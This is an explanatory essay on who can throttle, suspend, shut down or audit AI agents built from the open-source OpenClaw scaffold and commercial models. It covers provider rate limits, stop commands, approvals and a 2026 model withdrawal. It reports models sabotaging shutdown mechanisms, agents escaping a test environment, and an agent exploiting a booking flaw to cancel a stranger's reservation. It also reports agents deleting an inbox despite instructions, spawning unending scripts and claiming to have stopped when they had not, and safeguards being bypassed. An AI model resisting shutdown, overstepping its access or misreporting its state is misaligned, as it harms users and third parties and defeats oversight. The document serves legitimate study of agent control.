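# Where shutdown and control duties belong when AI agents run on open-source software and commercial models

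## How a self-run AI agent is put together, and what it means to stop it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps with little human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits, an agent can read an inbox, change computer code or pay a bill, and the outcome of each step shapes the next. Some companies sell agents as finished products and run every part themselves. Many people instead assemble their own from parts that belong to different firms: a commercial model accessed over the internet, free software on a rented machine, and ordinary accounts for email, code and money.

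This divided ownership matters because lawmakers have begun to write rules for stopping AI systems that cause harm, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House in July 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that the image of a switch is misleading because many actors share control over an agent, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running at another. How well a duty to stop an agent works therefore depends on the power of whoever has to carry it out, and identifying who holds that power requires examining the agent's parts.

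### A programmer's assistant

A self-employed programmer might want an agent to help with routine work. She rents a small server from a hosting company and installs OpenClaw, a free, open-source program for running personal agents. She opens an account with a model provider, a company that sells access to a model running on its own or rented servers, and copies the provider's key into OpenClaw. Then she connects her email, the repository for her clients' code, and a payment account. She messages the agent from her phone, telling it to pay the hosting bills as they come in and fix the small faults that clients report.

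OpenClaw is the scaffold here, the software that sends prompts to the model, reads the replies and carries out the actions they specify. The programmer is the operator because she installed the scaffold, supplied its accounts and keys, and runs the agent.

Every job runs as a loop. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of the software's manual, the loop takes in a message, assembles the context, calls the model, executes tools and saves the record. With a new bill in the inbox, it goes like this:

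1. The scaffold builds a prompt out of its own standing instructions, notes and files from its workspace, descriptions of the available tools, and the conversation so far.
2. It sends the prompt, with the programmer's key, to the model API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a provider's model. The provider performs inference, which means running the trained model to produce output, and returns the result.
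3. The result contains a tool call, a written request that the scaffold do something. In this case it names a mail-search tool and gives a search word, "invoice".
4. The scaffold runs the search on the mail service, using the programmer's credential (a password, key or token that lets software use an account).
5. The scaffold adds what it found to the record and sends the model a new prompt. The next reply may request the attached bill, and a later one a payment of $40 to the hosting company.

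The loop ends when the model returns an answer with no further tool call, when someone cancels the run, or when a time limit expires. OpenClaw's default limit is 48 hours, so one message can start work that lasts two days. An operator can also remove the limit.

### Text and action

The model never accesses the mail service or the payment account itself. It emits text, and the scaffold carries out the action the text describes. Perez explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and execution depends on the program that holds the account. In OpenClaw, for example, if an OpenAI model reaches its output limit halfway through writing a tool call, the scaffold finishes the calls it had already accepted but never runs the incomplete one.

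An agent's scaffold is conventional software, which makes the agent easier to stop in some respects. Revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works on the scaffold whatever the model writes. The model may write that it refuses to shut down, but this has no effect unless the scaffold has permissions that would let it act on the refusal.

An order to stop that someone types to the agent is also text, added to the prompt with everything else. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, covering over 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The set-ups were artificial, so the results do not show how often a working agent would do the same. Agents can also obey too easily. Perez describes a case from Shapira and colleagues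 in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A dependable stop mechanism has to be outside the model, in something the agent cannot alter, and it has to check who is giving the order.

### Who owns what

Six kinds of party stand behind the programmer's assistant.

| Party | In the example | What it owns or controls |
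|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company that issued the API key | The model, the service that runs it, and the programmer's customer account |
| Maintainer | The OpenClaw Foundation and its contributors | The official code and future releases |
| Operator | The programmer | The installed copy, its settings, its stored credentials and its records |
| Tool and account services | The email, code-hosting and payment companies | The accounts, and the rules on what a login may do |
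| Server host | The company that rents out the server | The physical machine and the rental contract |
| Chip and power suppliers | Processor makers, electricity utilities | The supply of hardware and of current |

The operator's copy has considerable practical power. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, a component called the Gateway holds the messaging connections, settings and credentials together. Sandboxing, which confines a program to an isolated environment, is off by default, and commands run directly on the Gateway's machine without requiring approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the agent can therefore run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and send messages to anyone its channels reach. The maintainers regard this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator, and they leave her to add restrictions. They also warn that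 everyone who can message the agent shares the authority she has given it.

An agent may run on a large cloud company's servers, or on the user's own hardware with no hosting company involved. The installation guides listed alongside OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) cover Azure, Google's cloud, DigitalOcean, Hetzner and Oracle, as well as the Raspberry Pi, a small computer that can run at home.

The maintainer is harder to classify, because OpenClaw has grown quickly and has close ties to one of the model providers. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in Austria. In February 2026, he announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation. Red Hat, a founding member, says the foundation was announced in July. The foundation is an American non-profit that keeps the code under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy, change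 and run it. According to OpenClaw, Steinberger still makes the technical decisions while leading a team inside OpenAI that works on shared improvements. OpenAI is also a major donor, though the University of Michigan gives more. Despite these ties between organisations, copies of OpenClaw run on the machines of people like the programmer.

The number of OpenClaw copies in use is uncertain. In its founding announcement, the Foundation reported 4.5 million new "claws", its word for agents, a week, but that figure doesn't measure how many agents are still running. On GitHub, where the maintainers publish the code, OpenClaw had about 359,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 73,000 forks (copies of the repository under other people's control) on 17 April 2026. Version 2.0 had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 proposed code changes, by OpenClaw's count.

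The copies also don't all run the same code. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), the maintainers published version 2026.11.3 on 10 November and, on the same day, fixes to a September release line that they had already retired. Version 2026.11.5 was in testing at the time. Stopping "OpenClaw" therefore means stopping a large and changing set of separate installations.

### Six places to halt a running agent

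Perez distinguishes six places where a halt can take effect. The table describes them in the terms used above, so Perez's "deployer" is the operator, who is the programmer here.

| Site | What a halt there achieves | What it leaves running or undone | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends further output | The scaffold may still carry out instructions it has already received | Model provider |
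| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the agent's access to a tool | The scaffold may retry, substitute another tool or reroute the task | Operator |
| The scaffold's server | Stops the scaffold | Someone can start it again elsewhere; the model still serves other callers | Operator or server host |
| The model's servers | Stops the model answering requests | The scaffold keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
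| The compute hardware | Withholds the processors | Today's export controls govern who acquires chips, not how they operate | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Stops the local equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs | Utility or data centre |

Perez does not present this list as complete or as a shutdown sequence. He adds another place to intervene, based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment. The agents were supposed to be isolated but were passing messages through a shared store of software components, a channel that could have been cut.

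A provider can stop a model's output for one customer by refusing that customer's requests, without affecting anyone else. Shutting down the model's servers cuts off every customer who depends on them. The programmer sees the same result in both cases, because the API stops responding.

Perez's allocation seems too narrow for the tools and services in this example, because the programmer shares control of them with the companies that provide them. She can disconnect her mailbox from the scaffold, but the email company can also lock the mailbox, and the payment company can freeze the account, without her help and without touching the scaffold.

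The last column does not include the maintainers, who write the scaffold and are the people the public is most likely to associate with the agent. They typically control none of the six sites. They can change what the next release makes possible, but that does not let them halt a copy that is already running.

### Four things "stop" can mean

Throttling an agent means limiting how fast or how much it can act, without stopping it. The provider could limit the programmer's key to ten requests a minute, or the payment company could cap transfers at $100 a day. The assistant would still sort mail and pay small bills.

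Suspending an agent means halting it in a way that lets it resume. The provider might freeze the key while it looks into a complaint, or the programmer might pause the scaffold overnight. In either case, the half-finished job stays on her server. An operator can also suspend an agent by accident. Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026), eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart, so an operator who reboots the server to kill a runaway job may find the job running again a few minutes later.

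Shutting the agent down means ending its operation so that it does not resume unless someone deliberately restarts it. The programmer would have to stop the scaffold, cancel its scheduled jobs and make sure that the server does not relaunch it automatically. A provider does not shut the agent down by closing her key, because the scaffold is still there and can continue with another key or through failover, the automatic switch to a different model or provider when the first stops responding.

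An audit uses reliable records to establish what the agent did, under whose authority, and whether that was allowed, but it does not stop the agent. If $4,000 went to the wrong recipient, someone would need to find out which message started the run, which reply requested the payment, whose credential the scaffold used, and whether the programmer had permitted payments of that size. The programmer holds some of these records, the provider holds others, and the payment company has its own. Without them, anyone deciding whether to let the agent resume would be guessing.

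A public authority might require any of the first three measures through a stop order, a binding instruction to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. Whoever receives the order then has to confirm that the measure has worked, and outward signs can be misleading. For instance, when one program waits on an OpenClaw run, the wait ends by default after 30 seconds with the status "timeout", but the run itself continues.

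### New output, queued actions, completed effects

Suppose a forged email has misled the programmer's assistant. The model's latest reply contains three tool calls: transfer $900 to a new payee, upload a changed file to a client's repository, and email the client to say that the work is done. The provider disables the key after the transfer has gone through, while the upload is under way and before the scaffold has begun the email.

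The agent immediately stops receiving plans and tool calls from that model, which may be enough if the agent is still deciding what to do.

The upload and the email are queued actions that no longer need the model, because the scaffold already has the text that requests them. To prevent them, someone must intervene at the scaffold or its server, or withdraw the credentials at the repository and the mail service. Actions can also be queued at outside services. If the transfer had been scheduled for Friday, the instruction would be waiting at the payment company, and even destroying the programmer's server would not cancel it.

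The $900 is a completed effect, which Perez calls the blind spot of stopping. Such effects include messages sent, orders and payments placed, and database entries and records changed. Stopping the agent at any of the six sites does not reverse them. They need a repair, such as a refund or a correction, and the power to make it usually belongs to the outside service or to the person who received the message or the money.

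A small case from August 2026 shows how soon an agent can reach this stage. Willison (2026) recorded an OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, that found an Australian gym's booking site did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested the flaw by cancelling the place of the first person on a waiting list, then told its user that they had moved from fourth place to third. This report came too late for anyone to prevent the cancellation by stopping the agent. Anthropic could have closed the account, or the operator could have unplugged the machine, but only someone with control over the gym's bookings could have put the stranger back on the list.

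An agent is easier to halt when one company runs the model, the scaffold and the servers, because that company can cut off new output and clear the queue without asking anyone. OpenAI's Dots are an example. Fortune ("OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...", December 2026) describes them as able to browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Emails that have arrived and purchases that have gone through are still under other companies' control. If OpenAI sold the programmer only access to a model, it could stop the output but not clear the queue, which would be on a server it does not run.

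## What the model provider can stop, slow and see

Every step the programmer's assistant takes depends on the model provider, because the scaffold has to send the model a new prompt to get the next step. The provider can intervene at each request, and a long job may involve hundreds. It can refuse one request, pass it to a weaker model, slow down all of a customer's requests, disable a key, close an account, or withdraw a model from everyone. The broader controls require less knowledge of what a particular agent is doing, but they affect more people who have done nothing wrong.

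### Refusing or diverting a request

A model may decline a request because its developer trained it to, or separate software may block the exchange. Anthropic uses both methods. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the separate software as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs for signs of harm and can block the response. They protect Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June 2026. According to AESOP Academy (2026), a classifier can decline a request partway through, and the API then gives the calling software a reason. The scaffold determines what happens next and might try again, alert the operator or switch to another model.

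Anthropic can also divert requests made to Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's output) go automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable. An agent whose request is diverted still gets a reply, so its loop continues with the weaker model. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

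The classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic prefers to block some requests that are probably harmless rather than risk missing harmful ones, and it made this safety margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model. A later model, Claude Opus 5, diverts fewer cybersecurity exchanges. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe checks the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) on every request and sends anything suspicious to a second check.

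These filters look for dangerous subjects, so they are poorly suited to catching many of the things that can go wrong with an agent. The forged email in the earlier example led to a $900 transfer, a file upload and a message to a client, none of which involves biology or hacking. A filter strict enough to stop the transfer would probably also block payments for hosting bills, because the provider doesn't know which payees the programmer has approved.

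A provider could also add a line to the prompt telling the model to stop, but the model may not comply, so this is much less dependable than a block. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite such an instruction. Models misbehaved much less often, about 16% of the time, in the benign scenarios of a January 2026 preprint, but even that would be a high failure rate for an emergency stop. The provider can avoid this risk by declining to run the inference.

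### Limiting speed and spending

Providers already throttle their customers, mostly to share out capacity and prevent accidental overspending. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a page of the company's developer manual, the Claude API uses an algorithm known as a token bucket. The "tokens" here are permits. The bucket holds at most *B* of them and refills at a steady rate *r*. Each request uses up one permit, and the API rejects requests while the bucket is empty. A customer can never start a period with more than *B* permits and gains at most *rt* more over a time *t*, so the number of requests *N* that get through in that time has a ceiling:

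*N*(*t*) ≤ *B* + *rt*

In this illustrative example, the assistant normally sends 12 requests a minute, or 120 in ten minutes. The provider becomes suspicious and limits the programmer's key to a bucket of 5 permits that refills at 2 a minute. Each request uses one permit, so over the next ten minutes the assistant can make at most 5 + (2 × 10) = 25 requests, about a fifth of its usual number.

But suppose that just before the cut, the forged email had led the model to write a script that forwards the programmer's mail to a stranger, and the scaffold had started running it. At five messages a second, the script would send 3,000 in the same ten minutes. It makes no requests to the model, so even cutting the limit to zero would not slow it. Throttling inference slows an agent's decisions, but it affects the agent's actions only when each action needs a new decision.

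Anthropic's published limits are also far above what one assistant needs. The lowest of its three standard sets allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, the current version, which is more than 300 times the assistant's normal pace. New customers may start lower, which Anthropic describes as a precaution against fraud and abuse. The limits cover a customer's whole organisation, so creating more keys does not add capacity. The customer can also set tighter limits on separate workspaces. Anthropic caps how fast usage can grow, too. An organisation can go only one step above its recent peak each minute, which would slow someone who suddenly launched a thousand agents.

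The monthly spending cap is likely to stop a runaway assistant first. On Anthropic's Start tier it is $500, and when a customer reaches it the API pauses until the first day of the next month. At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens, a request with 20,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 22.5 cents. Ignoring discounts for repeated text, an assistant that sends 12 such requests a minute would reach the cap in about three hours, long before OpenClaw's default 48-hour limit. The cap is therefore a fairly effective way to suspend an assistant, even though Anthropic built it for billing. However, it would cut off a legitimate job just as quickly, and a customer can ask for a higher tier.

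The scaffold has to interpret the interruption correctly. Anthropic's API returns the same error type for a brief rate limit and for the monthly cap. For the cap, the error message gives the date when access resumes, but the response lacks the field that tells software how many seconds to wait. A scaffold that does not distinguish the two cases may keep sending requests that cannot succeed.

### Disabling keys and closing accounts

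When a provider disables an API key, it rejects every request that carries that key. Closing a customer's account disables all of the customer's keys. The provider can take either step without understanding what the agent is doing. It only has to decide that the customer should lose access, and it often decides this after much of the harm has happened.

OpenAI has repeatedly announced bans on accounts behind online propaganda campaigns. A ban takes away a group's access to the model, but what the group has already published on other companies' websites stays there until those companies remove it.

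A provider that acts sooner will have weaker evidence and will cut off more innocent customers. In *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal*, an unconfirmed complaint on Google's developer forum, a user denied having used OpenClaw or any other outside tool and reported still waiting for a decision more than 72 hours after appealing against a lockout. Three days without access could harm someone whose agent pays bills or maintains clients' code.

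### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The broadest control is to withdraw a model from every customer. A provider can do this as long as the model runs only on servers that the provider or its cloud partners control. Anthropic did this in June 2026, three days after a launch.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the classifiers described above. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. On Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials in the Trump administration about a report in which its researchers had got past the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models on its cloud platform. At least five other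 companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours later.

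Sorting users by nationality would be especially hard when agents are involved. An API key identifies the account holder, which may be a company with staff from twenty countries, and an agent may work overnight with no user present. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish users' nationality.

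The evidence behind the order is still disputed. Anthropic says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but outsiders can test its claim about other models. They can't test the government's reasoning in the same way because, as Perez points out, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. Perez also notes that an executive order from earlier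 that month expressly did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

Access returned in stages:

- **26 June:** the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- **30 June:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. His letter, which Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country.
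- **1 July:** Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services, and planned to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms as quickly as it could.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Perez notes that current provisions for stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged, evidence-based return to service.

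Anthropic could switch the models off within hours, but it could not identify the group of people the order singled out, so it cut off every user of a model that it describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An order against a particular key, account or model would have avoided this problem, because the provider can already tell which requests belong to each.

The withdrawal also did not necessarily stop the agents that had been using Fable. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an operator could switch the scaffold to Opus 4.8 and keep using the same account. Some operators may already have set up failover to another model.

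### What the provider sees and how long it keeps it

The provider receives every prompt in full, including the results of earlier tool calls, and produces every reply. In the forged-email case, it would have the email's text, the model's request for the $900 transfer, and whatever the scaffold later reported about the payment. It would not see the payment itself, so if the scaffold wrongly reported that the transfer had failed, the provider's own records would not show the mistake.

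How much the provider sees beyond that depends on where the tools run. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, from tools that run in the customer's environment, such as the one for running commands. When a model operates a customer's screen, the stored screenshots stay with the customer. OpenClaw runs commands on the operator's machine, so a provider sees the command the model wrote and any output the scaffold sends back. With the mail-forwarding script, the provider might see the script's text and a line confirming that it had started, but nothing about the 3,000 messages that followed.

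A provider also cannot directly see the calls an agent makes to competing providers' models. If the programmer uses Claude for coding and an OpenAI model for email, each company sees only part of the agent's work, and an investigator would have to combine both companies' records.

The companies keep what they do see for limited periods:

| Arrangement | What the provider stores | How long |
|---|---|---|
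| OpenAI API, by default | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Up to 30 days, with exceptions such as legal requirements |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, by default | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, then deletion unless a safety investigation or legal duty applies |
| Anthropic's zero data retention, on eligible models and features | No prompts or responses once the API has replied | Not applicable |
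| Content that Anthropic's safety systems flag, under any arrangement | Inputs and outputs | Up to 2 years |

The first row comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default for its remaining models, although a separate commercial policy covers customers without a special arrangement.

Customers with confidential material can ask for zero data retention. The provider can still block a request as it arrives, because the classifiers still run, but it cannot look back at unflagged exchanges. Looking back matters more with agents, since each step of a harmful job may appear innocent. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains the 30-day retention rule by saying that some misuse only becomes detectable across many requests. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the list of covered models on 9 November 2026. An organisation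 that has not enabled retention gets an error when it tries to use Fable 5, so a customer normally has to accept retention to use the model.

Both companies are trying to ease this trade-off. Anthropic is offering some business customers temporary zero retention on Fable while it introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's system looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with the customer's keys. With either approach, an investigator might need the customer's cooperation to read the original exchange, which is a problem if the customer is the suspect.

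Even under the default terms, if a client notices a wrong payment after six weeks, the provider may already have deleted its copy of the conversation. The provider may also be the wrong company to ask. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment.

### Recognising a third-party scaffold

An authority that wanted to halt every agent running on OpenClaw might ask model providers to reject OpenClaw's traffic. Providers could do this only if they could distinguish that traffic from other software's. The best evidence that they can comes from a billing dispute.

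Anthropic sells access to Claude mainly through subscriptions, which cover use in its own applications for a flat monthly fee, and API keys, which bill developers for what they use. Many people had connected OpenClaw to a subscription, which was much cheaper for an agent that runs all day. In April 2026 Anthropic blocked this, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported, and told users to pay by usage instead. Its notice to customers, reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, said enforcement would begin with OpenClaw on 4 April and extend to other scaffolds later.

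In May, VentureBeat described a plan to let subscribers use outside tools again, on a separate monthly credit. Several accounts say the plan took effect in June, but Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that the company paused it on 15 June and that third-party apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. The plan is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic believed it could detect than of how it charges now.

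Anthropic's detection of outside tools seems to have been imperfect. Junaid (2026), in *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps*, a frustrated customer writing in July, reports that the company had looked for a file with a particular name in the user's working folder and had charged some people who were not using an outside tool. Other developers had written software to make outside scaffolds work with subscriptions, and according to Junaid, Anthropic began charging for that traffic overnight. The post is openly hostile to Anthropic and repeats the June billing error, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is plausible that developers were trying to disguise outside tools while Anthropic tried to detect them.

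Outside software is also easier to detect on a subscription than on an API key. Anthropic reserves subscription logins mainly for its own applications and says it may enforce the rule without notice, whereas API keys are normally used by outside software. A provider could probably still recognise an unmodified copy of OpenClaw from its standing instructions and tool descriptions, which arrive with the prompts. But anyone may edit the code, and an operator who expected a block could change the instructions and descriptions in an afternoon. An order to reject OpenClaw's traffic would mostly catch operators who had not tried to hide.

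## What the open-source scaffold can stop, and who controls it

The scaffold receives every tool call before anything happens outside the model. The provider and the payment company each see part of the $900 transfer. OpenClaw, running on the programmer's server, has the email, the request and the credential before the money moves, so it can still stop the transfer. A control in OpenClaw can block one transfer and still allow payments for hosting, which neither company could easily do.

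The scaffold can't track work after passing it to another program. It processes the command that starts a mail-forwarding script, but the 3,000 messages the script sends are not tool calls, so they don't pass through the scaffold one by one.

### Stopping a run

The programmer can stop her assistant from her phone by sending "stop". OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists twenty English phrases that abort a run, including "halt" and "please stop", and equivalents in eight other languages. The phrase has to be the whole message. By default, OpenClaw passes any other message that arrives during a run to the model as guidance for its next step. "Stop paying that invoice" is not on the list, so it would probably go to the model, which might not follow it.

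The `/stop` command ends the current run. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the project's code, it also clears the follow-up messages waiting in that conversation and stops any sub-agents, which are agents that a run starts to share its work. If software instead cancels a single run by its ID, OpenClaw stops that run's sub-agents too but leaves unrelated queues alone.

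Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a separate command. According to an older copy of its manual, OpenClaw moves a slow command to the background after ten seconds by default and kills it after 30 minutes. At five messages a second, the mail-forwarding script could send 9,000 messages in that time. The manual's advice for ending such a program sooner is to ask the agent to run a kill command, which makes the stop depend on the model again. The programmer could also log in to her server and kill the script herself.

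In February 2026, Willison quoted a user who had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her instruction to confirm was only text in the prompt. An approval rule in the scaffold would have held each command until she answered.

"Stop" also means different things in different scaffolds. In Hermes Agent, a competitor to OpenClaw, `/stop` kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. OpenClaw has another command that stops the Gateway itself, which users often confuse with `/stop`, according to the how-to site All Things How. A stop order telling operators to "send the stop command" would therefore produce different results on different machines.

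### Approvals, sandboxes and limits

An approval prompt suspends one action without stopping the rest of the agent or any programs already running. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes three permission policies for commands on the operator's machine: block them all, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. A second setting determines whether OpenClaw asks the operator for approval every time, only for unlisted commands, or never. Each approval covers one exact command, and OpenClaw refuses to run it if someone changes it while the request is waiting.

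The operator has to turn these protections on, because the default is what the maintainers call "YOLO mode". The rules cover commands rather than consequences, so a separate payment tool would need its own rule. OpenClaw keeps the approval settings in a file on the machine that runs the commands. An agent with unrestricted access to that machine could presumably edit the file, which is a good reason to confine the agent to a sandbox.

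A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do to its surroundings. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave. The team gave each agent its own virtual machine, which kept it away from their personal files and let them choose which accounts it could use. But a sandboxed agent that holds the programmer's payment credential can still spend her money. Shutting down the sandbox would stop the programs inside it, but it would not stop transfers already queued elsewhere.

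OpenClaw can also throttle an agent. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, a session can run eight child agents at once by default, and any more wait in a queue. This doesn't limit what each child agent may do. A separate circuit breaker ends some runs that appear to be running up costs while idle. The provider's monthly spending cap is harder for an agent to tamper with than these limits because it is on the provider's computers.

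### Work that starts again

Stopping a run does not necessarily stop the next one. Shapira and colleagues describe two ways an OpenClaw agent can start work without a new message from its owner. A "heartbeat" wakes it every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist, and a scheduled task, or cron job, starts at a set time. If the programmer sends `/stop` at 9 p.m., the agent may be working again by 9:30. OpenClaw has separate commands for disabling and removing scheduled tasks.

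Agents can create this kind of lasting work by accident. In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep updating and checking a file. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. In another, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other. They kept going for at least nine days, and one of them created a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. Bugs in OpenClaw often stopped heartbeats and scheduled tasks from running during the study, so operators using a version without those bugs might see more of this accidental work.

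| Control | Current run | Queued work | Child agents and programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one run by its number | Ends | Unrelated queues remain | Its child agents stop |
| `/stop` in a chat | Ends | That conversation's queue is empty | Child agents stop; background programs need a separate kill |
| Approval prompt | Waits at one command | That command does not run yet | No effect on programs already running |
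| Disable a scheduled task | Continues | That task does not start again | No effect on programs already running |
| Stop the Gateway | Ends | Some tasks may resume after a restart | Separate programs may survive |

The programmer would need several of these controls to shut the assistant down, and would then have to check that nothing was still running.

### Checking who is giving the command

*Agents of Chaos* reports the case Perez cites, in which an agent obeyed a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. The agent, Ash, talked with its owner, Chris, on Discord, a chat service where anyone can change their display name but each account keeps a permanent ID number. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and made privileged requests in a channel where Ash had already refused them. Ash noticed that the ID number had not changed and refused again.

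The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own suspicions there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner and complied. Several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses rather than measuring how common they are, so the case shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

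Ash also kept responding after it had apparently decided to stop. When a researcher pressed it to leave the server, it announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, and then answered the next person who spoke to it. It had no way to mute incoming messages or halt its own processing. An agent's statement that it has stopped is therefore poor evidence that it has.

A stop command should go to software that checks the sender before the model sees the message. OpenClaw has such a mechanism. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, the Gateway handles a command from an approved sender immediately, bypassing the queue and the model, and ignores command-only messages from anyone else. The operator can identify herself by a permanent account number instead of a name.

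Moving the check outside the model does not help if the check relies on the wrong information. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's connection to another chat service, Nextcloud Talk. The code accepted a user if either their permanent ID or their display name matched an approved user's, so anyone could pass by copying an approved user's display name. The project's automated tests had confirmed that name matching worked, but nobody had tested whether it was safe. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

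A public authority would face the same check. The programmer's scaffold cannot recognise a regulator, so it should handle a message claiming to come from one like a message from any other stranger. Unless the programmer has approved the authority's account in advance, the authority has to send a stop order to her, and she has to carry it out.

### A design for stopping at any step

OpenClaw's controls mostly act on a whole run or on a single command. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design for companies that let agents work on their internal systems. A "reasoning plane" decides whether an action may go ahead, based on the agent's plan, what it has already done and who gave it authority. Four other planes enforce the decision using tools that large companies already have: network controls, identity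 systems, checks on the machine where the agent runs, and data controls. If a required plane cannot do its part, the action does not proceed.

The reasoning plane can intervene at seven "mediation points" in an agent's work. The examples below apply them to the forged email.

| Mediation point | What is happening | A possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Plan formation | The model sets out how to handle new bills | Ask the programmer to approve any plan that pays someone new |
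| Context retrieval | The scaffold looks for the bills | Search only mail from known suppliers |
| Tool selection | The model names the payment tool | Withhold the tool because a stranger's email prompted its use |
| Argument generation | The model fills in $900 and the payee | Reduce the amount or hold the request |
| Action commit | The request leaves for the payment company | Block it, the last chance to do so without a repair |
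| Output return | The payment company's reply arrives | Seek a refund before the agent continues |
| Audit emission | The system seals its record of the decision | Correct an incomplete record |

A system has Tallam's "stop-anywhere" property if it is present at all seven points and can interrupt the agent in six ways at each. It can pause the agent, escalate the decision to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back to an earlier state and try to undo what has happened since. Ordinary allow-or-deny systems usually act only at the action commit. The property requires only the ability to interrupt, so a system that has it may let most actions through untouched.

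Tallam also ties approval to an action's effect rather than to the tool's name. A rule requiring approval for external emails would not cover an agent that puts the same information in a calendar invitation, but a rule about sending information outside the company would cover both. For the programmer, a rule about payments to new people should apply whether the agent uses a payment tool or writes a script that does the same thing.

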